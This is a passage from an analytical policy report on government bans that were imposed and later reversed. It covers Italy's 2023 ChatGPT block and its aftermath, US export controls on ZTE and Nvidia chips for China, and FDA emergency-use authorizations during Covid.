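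*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper a year later and weakened its main finding. It used more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and measured output more broadly over four working days on each side of the ban. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' code, though Italians did close fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer lost time to its mistakes. But the paper measured experience crudely, counting anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced.

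In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) objected that four days is too short to study work that moves through cycles of design, testing and feedback. They tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. When Italians lost access, their productivity fell by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

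Bonabi and colleagues found that novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users did better without it. Both findings could be right if beginners without ChatGPT worked faster for a few days and then got stuck on problems they could not solve alone. The longer study is the better guide to the harm from a month-long block, but its results are also more exposed to unrelated differences between countries, such as public holidays.

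### Getting around the block

Many Italians immediately looked for a way around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries that had followed similar trends before the block. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 index of relative search interest. Over the week, the number of Italians using Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9%, while the use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

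Search data measure interest in VPNs rather than their use, and the study had no daily data on use. Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN were still counted as having lost access, so the studies probably understate the effect of a complete block. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available as well. The results therefore measure the loss of one convenient product, and a ban on all such tools could have had a much larger effect.

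### Share prices and analysts

Bertomeu and three co-authors compared the stock performance of Italian companies with that of matched companies elsewhere in Europe to test whether those whose business was more exposed to generative AI did worse during the block. The more exposed companies underperformed by about 8.7%, according to the summary of their working paper in Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*.

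That effect is surprisingly large, because a share price reflects profits expected over many years, and a month without a chatbot should reduce those profits very little. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for much longer, or other news may have hit the same companies in those weeks. If that fear was the cause, a block that officials quickly lift can still be expensive, because its main cost comes from what people expect next. The price data alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

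The evidence on financial analysts is easier to interpret. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian company. Comparing forecasts for the same company rules out most explanations specific to that company. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, especially for companies that few analysts followed, which suggests that traders were less sure what the shares were worth. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on the analysts and adds evidence, from software that detects AI-written text, that Italian analysts did use AI less during the block.

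A four-week block can show how much people already depend on a tool and how fast they find substitutes, but it shows much less about the effects of a lasting ban. Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT* announced on April 12 that the service might return by the end of the month, so from then on Italians had little reason to retrain staff or change suppliers. These studies also measured only the block's harms and did not estimate what Italians gained in privacy, so they cannot establish whether the block was worth it.

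### The fine and the court in Rome

The Garante concluded its full investigation on November 2, 2024, 19 months after the block began. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had not told people enough about the use of their data, had no proper age checks and had failed to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante. It also penalised OpenAI for the disputed publicity campaign. It fined the company €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign.

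A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount, and annulled the Garante's whole decision a year later. Its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), depended on which country's regulator was in charge. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main base in the EU answers chiefly to the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU when the Garante blocked ChatGPT, so each national authority could act alone. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante had brought formal charges.

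The Garante argued that it kept the right to punish violations that were complete by that date. The judge ruled that the regulator should have sent the entire case to Ireland, because a change of base transfers any case that has not reached a final decision. She added that under the Garante's theory a court would have to examine the violations before it could decide who could investigate them.

The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm still regards the outcome as, in practical terms, a defeat on the merits (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). In March 2026 the Garante was waiting for the judge's full reasoning before considering an appeal. No other European authority had by then published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and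 GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The urgent order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within four weeks, while the slower, more careful procedure ended with no penalty in force. The same article credits the block with the privacy notice, the training opt-out and the age checks, and argues that OpenAI would probably not have made such changes voluntarily. It also describes how Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta in 2024 to postpone training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, without a formal sanction. Regulators can therefore get results without a block, at least from a company with a large European business to protect.

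### DeepSeek and the limits of the pattern

The Garante issued the same kind of order in early 2025 against the two Chinese companies that run DeepSeek. Garante Privacy (2026) notes that the chatbot had been downloaded millions of times within days. The Cross-Border Data Forum article described this ban, unlike the month-long ChatGPT block, as still in force in March 2026 and attributed it to the companies' failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements.

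The regulator began in the same way both times, so the outcomes differed mainly because the companies responded differently. OpenAI wanted the Italian market enough to negotiate within days. Conditions for return give a regulator little leverage over a developer willing to stay away. The DeepSeek order also leaves a gap, since DeepSeek publishes its weights and Italians can run the model on their own machines without sending the company any data.

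The Rome judgment does not rule out similar blocks in future. The court noted that Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another country's regulator is in charge. These measures can last at most three months, which is long enough to repeat the April 2023 block but not to sustain an open-ended ban.

### The block against the five tests

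The grounds for the block were public and came from a law that had applied since 2018. The Garante had already used that law in February 2023 against another chatbot, the companion app Replika, so developers had some warning that it might act. They knew less about what would satisfy it, but after April 11 any rival could read what the Garante wanted from OpenAI and prepare for it.

The evidence supported the Garante's demands more strongly than its decision to act urgently. ChatGPT had been on the market for four months with the same training data and no age check, and only the leak was new. The lawyer Carlo Blengino, in a post quoted by Benedetto (2023), complained that the order did not explain why the matter was too urgent to wait for the full board. The Garante could have set the same conditions and deadlines while the service stayed open. Still, the block affected one country for a month,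 a much smaller step than a worldwide shutdown.

The block did poorly on equal treatment. Other chatbots had also learned from personal data on the internet, and Kreitmeir and Raschky list Claude and Google's Bard among the alternatives that stayed accessible. The Garante could reply that ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot and had just leaked its users' data. That is a good reason to act on ChatGPT first, but it doesn't justify leaving the others alone.

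The block's strongest feature was its exit conditions. The Garante gave OpenAI a written list of requirements, a deadline and a promise to suspend the order if OpenAI complied. None of the requirements concerned future models, whereas Anthropic regained its models in 2026 partly by making promises about later releases. The Italian conditions still left room for judgement, since the Garante accepted a looser age gate than the one it had described. The Garante also issued the list twelve days after the first order, so for almost half of the block OpenAI knew the complaints but had no list of remedies.

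Independent review was available but slow. The board's vote on April 8 was a check by the president's own colleagues. OpenAI had 60 days to challenge the April order in court, about twice as long as the block lasted. The judgment on the fine came three years later and did not decide whether the block was legal.

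## Export controls imposed and lifted: ZTE and Nvidia's chips for China

BIS had a history of imposing export controls and lifting them early, long before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. In 2018 it cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, from its American suppliers and restored its access 89 days later. From 2022 it changed the rules on selling Nvidia's AI chips to China several times, both tightening and loosening them. By late 2026 the reactions of sellers, buyers and Congress were visible.

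### How ZTE lost its American suppliers

In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations of US export rules. It had used American equipment to build networks in Iran, shipped telecommunications equipment to North Korea and misled investigators. It paid $892 million in penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). ZTE also accepted a seven-year denial order, which bars a company from receiving American exports, but BIS suspended the order provided ZTE kept to the settlement.

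ZTE then lied about disciplining the staff responsible. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) says the company admitted on March 6, 2018, to false statements in two earlier letters about 39 employees. Commerce said ZTE had rewarded the illegal activity with bonuses. BIS gave the company notice and a chance to respond, then activated the denial order on April 15. According to the law firm Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018), the ban took effect immediately and was to last until March 13, 2025.

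ZTE could not operate without American parts. It made 55 million phones a year, and Brookings' *Trump throws ZTE a lifeline as part of broader China strategy* notes that all of them contained American components. On May 9, ZTE told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Meyer, 2018, *One of the World’s Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*).

The ban on ZTE had a much firmer basis than the June 2026 order against Anthropic. ZTE had agreed to the penalty a year in advance, knew what would trigger it and had a chance to answer the charge. The ban's end was much less predictable than its imposition.

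### A settlement during trade talks

Four days after ZTE's notice, President Trump (2018) wrote in *Tweets of May 13, 2018* that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working to get ZTE "back into business fast", and that the ban had cost too many jobs in China. The next day, in a tweet quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018), he said the matter was "reflective of the larger trade deal" with China and noted that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies.

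China had refused to continue trade talks until Washington eased the ban, according to a Reuters report cited by Lawfare. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Axios' *Trump's trade war* (2018), reported that the two governments were close to a deal in which ZTE would get relief and China would remove tariffs on American farm products. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced a settlement on June 7 and denied that it was connected to the trade talks (Gillison, 2018, *US, China reach $1.4 bn ZTE deal*).

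BIS approved the settlement the next day. ZTE had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and put another $400 million in escrow within 90 days. Official documents put the total civil penalty at $1.761 billion, which includes $361 million that ZTE had paid in 2017. The company replaced its entire board and senior leadership. For ten years it must keep a compliance team that BIS selects and that answers to BIS. If ZTE breaks the terms, it can lose the escrow money and face a new ten-year ban.

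BIS ended the ban on July 13, once ZTE had paid and funded the escrow account. Unlike Anthropic in 2026, ZTE had known for five weeks exactly what would end its ban. But the final conditions were purely financial, and the compliance team would learn only later whether the company had become more honest. Fortune's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018) quotes Ross as saying, "We still retain the power to shut them down again."

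### Congress tries to restore the ban

A bipartisan group of senators tried to reverse the deal through the annual defence bill. Their amendment, which Senator Chris Van Hollen's office published in *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, would have reinstated the ban automatically. No official could have eased it until 30 days after the president certified that ZTE had gone a year without breaking US law and was cooperating fully with any investigations.

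These conditions for lifting the ban would have been written into law, and they concerned ZTE's conduct more than its money. Meeting them would have taken at least a year, which the company might not have survived, since it had stopped operating after less than a month without American parts.

The amendment passed despite late lobbying by Ross, according to WHYY's *Senators move to reverse Trump’s deal lifting sanctions on China’s ZTE*. The House had focused on banning government purchases of ZTE products. On July 19, six days after BIS lifted the ban, negotiators from both chambers agreed not to restore it. This met a key Chinese demand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump’s deal with China’s ZTE untouched* (2018). The final bill limited only the federal government's dealings with ZTE, Huawei and other Chinese state-controlled entities.

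The fine became an argument against the ban. Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018) cites congressional sources who said the Congressional Budget Office had counted the amendment as a cost because it would forgo $1.3 billion from the ZTE penalty. Lawmakers would have had to find that money elsewhere. One of the sources thought Democrats had not fought hard and had used the estimate as an excuse. The White House had also lobbied heavily.

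### Chips made to fit the limits

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The limits depended partly on a chip's interconnect speed, or how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then sold Chinese customers slightly slower versions. BIS later judged that these chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in The Republic of Agora, 2025).

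*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains why the limits were so easy to get around. Manufacturers could understate a chip's interconnect speed or let customers adjust it after the sale. Developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this was inefficient.

In October 2023, BIS stopped using interconnect speed as a test for export controls and extended the controls to many more chips, according to Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*. Nvidia responded by designing the H20 for China to meet the new limits.

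BIS did not reverse itself in these years, but because it published the exact limits, sellers could design products to fall just below them. Defenders of secrecy for the AI review framework fear that model developers would do the same.

### The H20 and the 15% share

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which effectively ended those sales. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

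Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, during trade talks with Beijing, the administration offered licences in exchange for 15% of the revenue, according to the timeline in Caixin Global's *US eases restrictions on Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026). The payment did not make the H20 less useful to the Chinese military, so any danger that justified blocking its sale in April remained in August.

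By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over possible "backdoors", hidden features that could let outsiders interfere with a chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips from August to October, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call, which attributed the missing orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter was $57 billion (Nvidia, *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025).

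### Permission for the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a considerably stronger chip only one generation behind its best. This time the government would get 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. The bureau had refused such licences by default, but would now consider each application individually.

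The H200 falls below the rule's two performance ceilings. Several conditions protect American customers. One limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped for use in the United States. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, which would have allowed roughly a million for China.

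Other conditions concern security. Buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and sellers may not supply military users. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated. The test does not show how the buyer will use them.

The US government collects its 25% share as an import tariff when chips made abroad enter the United States on their way to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* concludes that the easier licensing policy appears to be tied to this payment. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips go through the United States first.

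Beijing again limited purchases. In January Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to a report cited in eNCA's *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions*. The officials were also considering requiring companies to buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips.

A Commerce official told Congress on February 24 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, still described exports as "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Yet according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler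 had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

In August China let ByteDance and Tencent, two of its largest technology companies, take their first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that many were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

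Nvidia could not predict its own chip sales in China. In its August forecast for the coming quarter, it assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips there. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On November 17, interim chief executive Colette Kress told analysts that Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

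### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also abandoned a much broader chip control before companies had to comply with it. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on January 15 in the last days of the Biden administration, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and put the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control for the first time.

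The rule took effect immediately, but companies had until May 15 to comply with the licence requirements. Chip and AI executives protested that it would hold back development, and EU officials feared losing access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Trump administration dropped the rule in the week of the deadline, so companies that had prepared early had wasted their effort and would have lost nothing by waiting.

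BIS had announced only that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it, though Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), like most accounts, describes this as a rescission. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so its unenforced entry for model weights was still on the control list in June 2026.

The announcement also left exporters unsure which requirements still applied. A year later BIS had to issue guidance that sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States still needed a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that this requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so dropping the rule had not suspended it.

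### The rules in December 2026

On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. The same document introduced new controls, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

- Remote access: exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling.
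- More countries: licence requirements now cover Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.
- Existing services: data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The remote-access control closes a gap that let Chinese developers rent chips in a third country when they could not import them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had called this gap a path of least resistance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

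Morrison Foerster's list of changes does not include ending individual review for the H200, so Nvidia can apparently still apply for licences. The rules may change again. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and the investment bank Jefferies expects the new controls to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A loss that large would give Nvidia a strong reason to seek changes.

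### Did security controls become bargaining chips?

ZTE is the clearest example of a control turning into a bargaining chip, because the president's own tweets linked the company's relief to a trade deal. Ross's denial is hard to reconcile with those tweets. A fairer defence is that the ban was a punishment, and governments often end punishments through a settlement with a larger fine and closer supervision. But that does not explain why jobs in China should have counted in ZTE's favour.

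The H20 and H200 cases are more troubling because the original controls were meant to keep a dangerous capability from a rival. Trump presented the H200 decision as an agreement with Xi. BIS added conditions on military use and remote users, so the final rule did more than set a price. But the government's share of sales, which rose from 15% for the H20 to 25% for the stronger H200, is unrelated to the security risk.

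The claim doesn't fit the Diffusion Rule well. The administration dropped that rule after American companies and friendly governments protested, and there is no sign that it asked China for anything in return.

Axios' *Behind Congress's cave on penalizing ZTE* (2018) predicted lasting damage to American credibility in negotiations. That is plausible, because a government that has seen one security control lifted during trade talks has good reason to ask for the next to be lifted too. But Beijing's behaviour since then does not prove the prediction, since China would probably have asked anyway.

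### Stockpiles and substitutes

A buyer who expects officials to restore a ban should buy as much as possible while sales are legal. The Diffusion Rule made this easy by leaving four months between publication and compliance. Chips exported before the May deadline were exempt from its requirements if they arrived by mid-June. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS first made it public, which left buyers very little time to stock up.

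Chinese buyers did not stock up when the United States reopened sales, however. H20 sales after the reversal were only about 1% of what Nvidia had sold in the quarter of the April letter. That earlier figure may include some stockpiling, or it may just reflect demand for AI. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in late 2026 came only after Beijing loosened its own restrictions. Chinese companies may well have wanted more chips than their government let them buy.

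The evidence of substitution is stronger. James reports that Chinese-made chips dominated China's market by August 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export administration at Commerce, lists night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption among the technologies for which strict American controls encouraged foreign alternatives.

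But strict controls can lead China to replace American supply without any reversal. Huawei launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor in September 2023, when American chip controls were only getting tighter. Shares in Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, began a rise of more than 500% in September 2024, seven months before the H20 letter. The reversals probably made American supply look even less reliable, but China had already started to replace it.

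The substitutes have also not fully replaced Nvidia's chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. An export lawyer it quotes thinks the training may have happened in data centres abroad. If so, Chinese developers still preferred American chips for their most demanding work, even as their government discouraged purchases at home.

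### What flexibility gained

Defenders of flexible controls can point to ZTE. If BIS had kept the ban in place until 2025, the United States would not have obtained the additional $1.4 billion or a compliance team inside the company, and ZTE might have gone out of business. The threat of a second ban was also believable, because ZTE had just seen what the first one did.

But the flexible approach had already failed with ZTE. In 2017 BIS suspended the denial order in return for promises, which ZTE broke. The 2018 settlement put American-selected monitors inside the company, which made another lie easier to catch. That improvement came from better terms, and officials could have written similar ones into the first agreement.

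The United States gained much less from the chip reversals. Fifteen per cent of $50 million is $7.5 million. Its share of the later H200 sales was larger, perhaps $600 million if the 25% duty applied to all $2.4 billion. For comparison, Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter before those sales. Under the January rule, buyers also accepted screening and sellers accepted testing, but BIS could have imposed those conditions without taking a share of the money.

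### The case for keeping China dependent

The best argument for the reversals is that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Chinese developers who build their systems around Nvidia chips are slower to adopt Huawei's, and their purchases help pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Reinsch describes the strategy as flooding the world with American technology so that it becomes the global standard.

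ZTE depended on American parts, so a single US order was enough to stop a company with more than 70,000 employees. If ZTE had bought Chinese components for years, Washington would have had little to threaten it with.

But using this power gives every other customer a reason to become less dependent, so the strategy works best if buyers believe that supplies will continue. Between April 2025 and January 2026, however, the United States stopped sales of the H20 to China, allowed them again, and then allowed sales of the better H200. Beijing had good reason to treat each permission as temporary. The Institute for Security and Technology also warns of a more immediate problem, that H200 exports give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have and so help it develop better frontier models.

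Reinsch thinks both sides are too confident, because supporters of strict controls underestimate the harm to American industry and supporters of broad sales ignore how much technology will reach hostile users. The Chinese response since 2025 suggests a further weakness in the argument for sales, since allowing exports can make China dependent on American chips only if the Chinese government lets its companies buy them.

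### Where chips differ from hosted models

Unlike a hosted model, a chip belongs to the customer after delivery. This changes the effect of both a ban and its reversal.

| | Exported chips | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What a new ban stops | Future deliveries | All further use |
| What lifting a ban gives away | Chips that officials cannot recall | Access that officials can withdraw |
| How customers can prepare | Buy spare chips | Save answers or arrange another model |
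| How quickly customers feel a ban | When they need more chips or parts | Immediately |

Officials therefore take a greater risk when they lift a chip control too early than when they lift a model ban too early. If they had been wrong to lift the ban on Fable 5 in July 2026, they could have cut off access again the same day. An H200 in a Chinese data centre will keep working for years whatever Commerce decides. This makes quick reversals easier to defend for hosted models than for chips, although a sudden ban also does more immediate harm to a model's customers.

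Rented chips are closer to a hosted model, because a Chinese company that uses Nvidia hardware in Malaysia never possesses it and the data centre can end its access at any time. According to the dependence argument, renting serves the United States better than shipping H200s to China, since the customer relies on American technology without being able to keep it. Yet the November rule restricts remote access, even though the January rule had made it easier to ship the chips themselves.

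## Emergency-use authorizations granted and withdrawn, 2020-2021

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines, vaccines and medical tests can be sold. In an emergency, it can allow a product before the usual evidence exists, then withdraw permission if later evidence is unfavorable. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it reversed decisions on a malaria drug, on antibody tests and, for ten days, on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

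### What section 564 requires

The power to grant emergency-use authorizations comes from section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and dates from 2004. Companies normally may not sell an unapproved medicine, so an authorization is a temporary exception to a standing ban.

The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use. The text in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* accepts four grounds, three of which concern attacks, dangers to US forces or other threats the government has formally identified. The fourth is a public health emergency that could affect national security or the health of Americans abroad, and the secretary found one on February 4, 2020. The FDA can then authorize a product that meets four criteria:

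1. The disease is serious or life-threatening.
2. It is reasonable to believe, on all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective".
3. Its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved alternative is available.

The second criterion, that a product "may be effective," is the main concession because it requires less evidence than ordinary approval does (FDA guidance, quoted in Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021). The FDA must consider controlled trials if there are any, but it can authorize a product without them.

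The FDA must publish every decision to grant or end an authorization, with its reasons. For an unapproved product, it also sets conditions, as far as the emergency allows. These require telling patients that the product has only emergency authorization, what remains unknown about it, and that they may refuse it. They also require collecting reports of harm.

The statute requires periodic review and gives three grounds for revising or revoking an authorization: the emergency is over, the product no longer meets the criteria, or other circumstances make the change appropriate to protect public health or safety. The second ground is the most useful to a manufacturer because it applies the test the product has already passed once. The third is much vaguer. The statute also describes these decisions as "committed to agency discretion", which leaves courts little room to review them, so outside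 checks depend heavily on the published reasons.

### Hydroxychloroquine

President Trump promoted hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine at a press briefing on March 19, 2020. Nine days later the FDA authorized both for Covid. The FDA (2020) described the support for them in its authorization letter as "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data". It allowed only drugs from the national stockpile, and only for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial.

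The FDA (2020) described the March evidence in more detail when it revoked the authorization on June 15. Laboratory studies had shown an effect on the virus. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients described improvement over an unspecified control group, and a nonrandomized French survey of 20 patients found less virus after treatment. The drugs' side effects were well known from their use in treating malaria and lupus, and doctors were already prescribing them widely for Covid.

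The best new evidence came from RECOVERY, a British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments. Among 1,542 patients given hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 who received usual care. The results were consistent with anything from a 2% lower to a 26% higher risk of death, so the difference could have been due to chance, but a worthwhile benefit was unlikely.

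FDA pharmacologists had meanwhile found a mistake in the laboratory argument. The published studies compared the concentration of the drug in the lungs with the concentration in the fluid around infected cells in a dish. Because the drug builds up inside cells, the studies should have used the concentration of free drug outside the cells in the lungs, which was far too low at the authorized doses to stop the virus. A dose high enough to work would have been toxic. The analysis re-examined publications the FDA had relied on in March, so in principle the agency could have caught the mistake before authorizing the drugs.

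The monitoring attached to the authorization contributed much less. By late May the stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of treatment, but doctors had reported outcomes for only 1,763 patients. The FDA didn't know how many courses the states had passed on to hospitals, and many may never have reached a patient. Even complete reports would have lacked a comparison group. Officials learned from a trial in another country that the drug did not work.

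Waiting for good evidence had value. On May 22 researchers published a large study of hydroxychloroquine based on an international patient registry, and FDA staff began to evaluate it. The study was retracted two weeks later, on the day RECOVERY's investigators announced that they were ending the hydroxychloroquine part of their trial. If the FDA had revoked the authorization because of the registry study, it would have been right about the drug but would have relied on worthless evidence.

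BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* points out that the FDA took more than six weeks to act after it first raised safety concerns. This criticism is only partly fair, because the FDA had warned doctors about heart-rhythm problems on April 24 and revoked the authorization ten days after the RECOVERY announcement.

The revocation also let some use of the drugs continue. Patients who had started them could stay on them if their doctors thought it necessary, trials went on, and hydroxychloroquine stayed on the market for its approved uses.

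### Antibody tests

An antibody test checks the blood for signs of a past infection. It cannot reliably show whether someone is infected now, so the FDA gave these tests lower priority than tests that detect the virus. On March 16, 2020, it let companies sell them without authorization if they had checked the tests themselves, notified the agency and labelled them as unreviewed. Only some certified laboratories were supposed to use them.

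Shah and Shuren, who were senior FDA officials, defend the FDA's original policy in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*. They argue that early tests helped researchers estimate how far the virus had spread and study whether antibodies give immunity. But they also describe companies that falsely claimed FDA approval, or sold their tests for diagnosis or home use.

*FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, reports that 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market through this route by the end of April. On May 4, when it had authorized only 12 antibody tests, the FDA gave manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorization.

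Even a fairly accurate test can mislead when few people have had the disease. Suppose 1% of a population of 10,000 has been infected, and a test detects all 100 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will give 100 true positives and 198 false ones, so someone who took a positive result as proof of immunity would usually be wrong.

The government also began to evaluate the tests itself, at the National Cancer Institute. By November 2020 the FDA had removed 167 tests from its list of those allowed to stay on sale. By early 2021 it had found that two-thirds of the applications for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data.

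Few of those tests lost an authorization, because most had never had one. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* counts only 40 authorized commercial tests by August 2020, and *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* mentions two revocations by December, so Quartz cannot be right that the FDA dropped its authorization of 225 tests.

The two FDA officials most directly responsible for antibody tests, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later rejected the March policy. According to Oakes (2021), in *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*, they wrote that, knowing what they knew by then, they would not have let the tests onto the market without review.

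The stricter approach also had drawbacks. In the first months of the pandemic, the FDA received more than 100 applications a month for Covid tests of all kinds, about as many as the responsible staff normally handled in a year. It published templates that told developers what to submit, and most found them helpful. But the agency revised one template six times by the end of May, and a developer who had followed an earlier version might have to repeat its experiments. In a survey by the HHS Office of Inspector General, 65% of developers said that keeping up with the changing requirements was at least somewhat challenging.

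Of the surveyed developers who had already been through both an emergency authorization and an ordinary device approval, 91% obtained authorization for their first Covid test, compared with 40% of those new to the FDA. The survey included only 22 of these experienced developers, and they may have made better tests. Still, publishing the rules evidently did not give newcomers an equal chance of authorization.

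### The Johnson & Johnson pause

The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine on February 27, 2021. On April 13, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors stop giving it because six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. More than 6.8 million people had received the vaccine by then (Schuchat and Marks, 2021, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*).

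The agencies wanted to pause the vaccine in the middle of a pandemic, after only six cases in 6.8 million doses, so they would have time to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. They also announced that the CDC's outside advisory committee would meet the following day and that the FDA would review its analysis.

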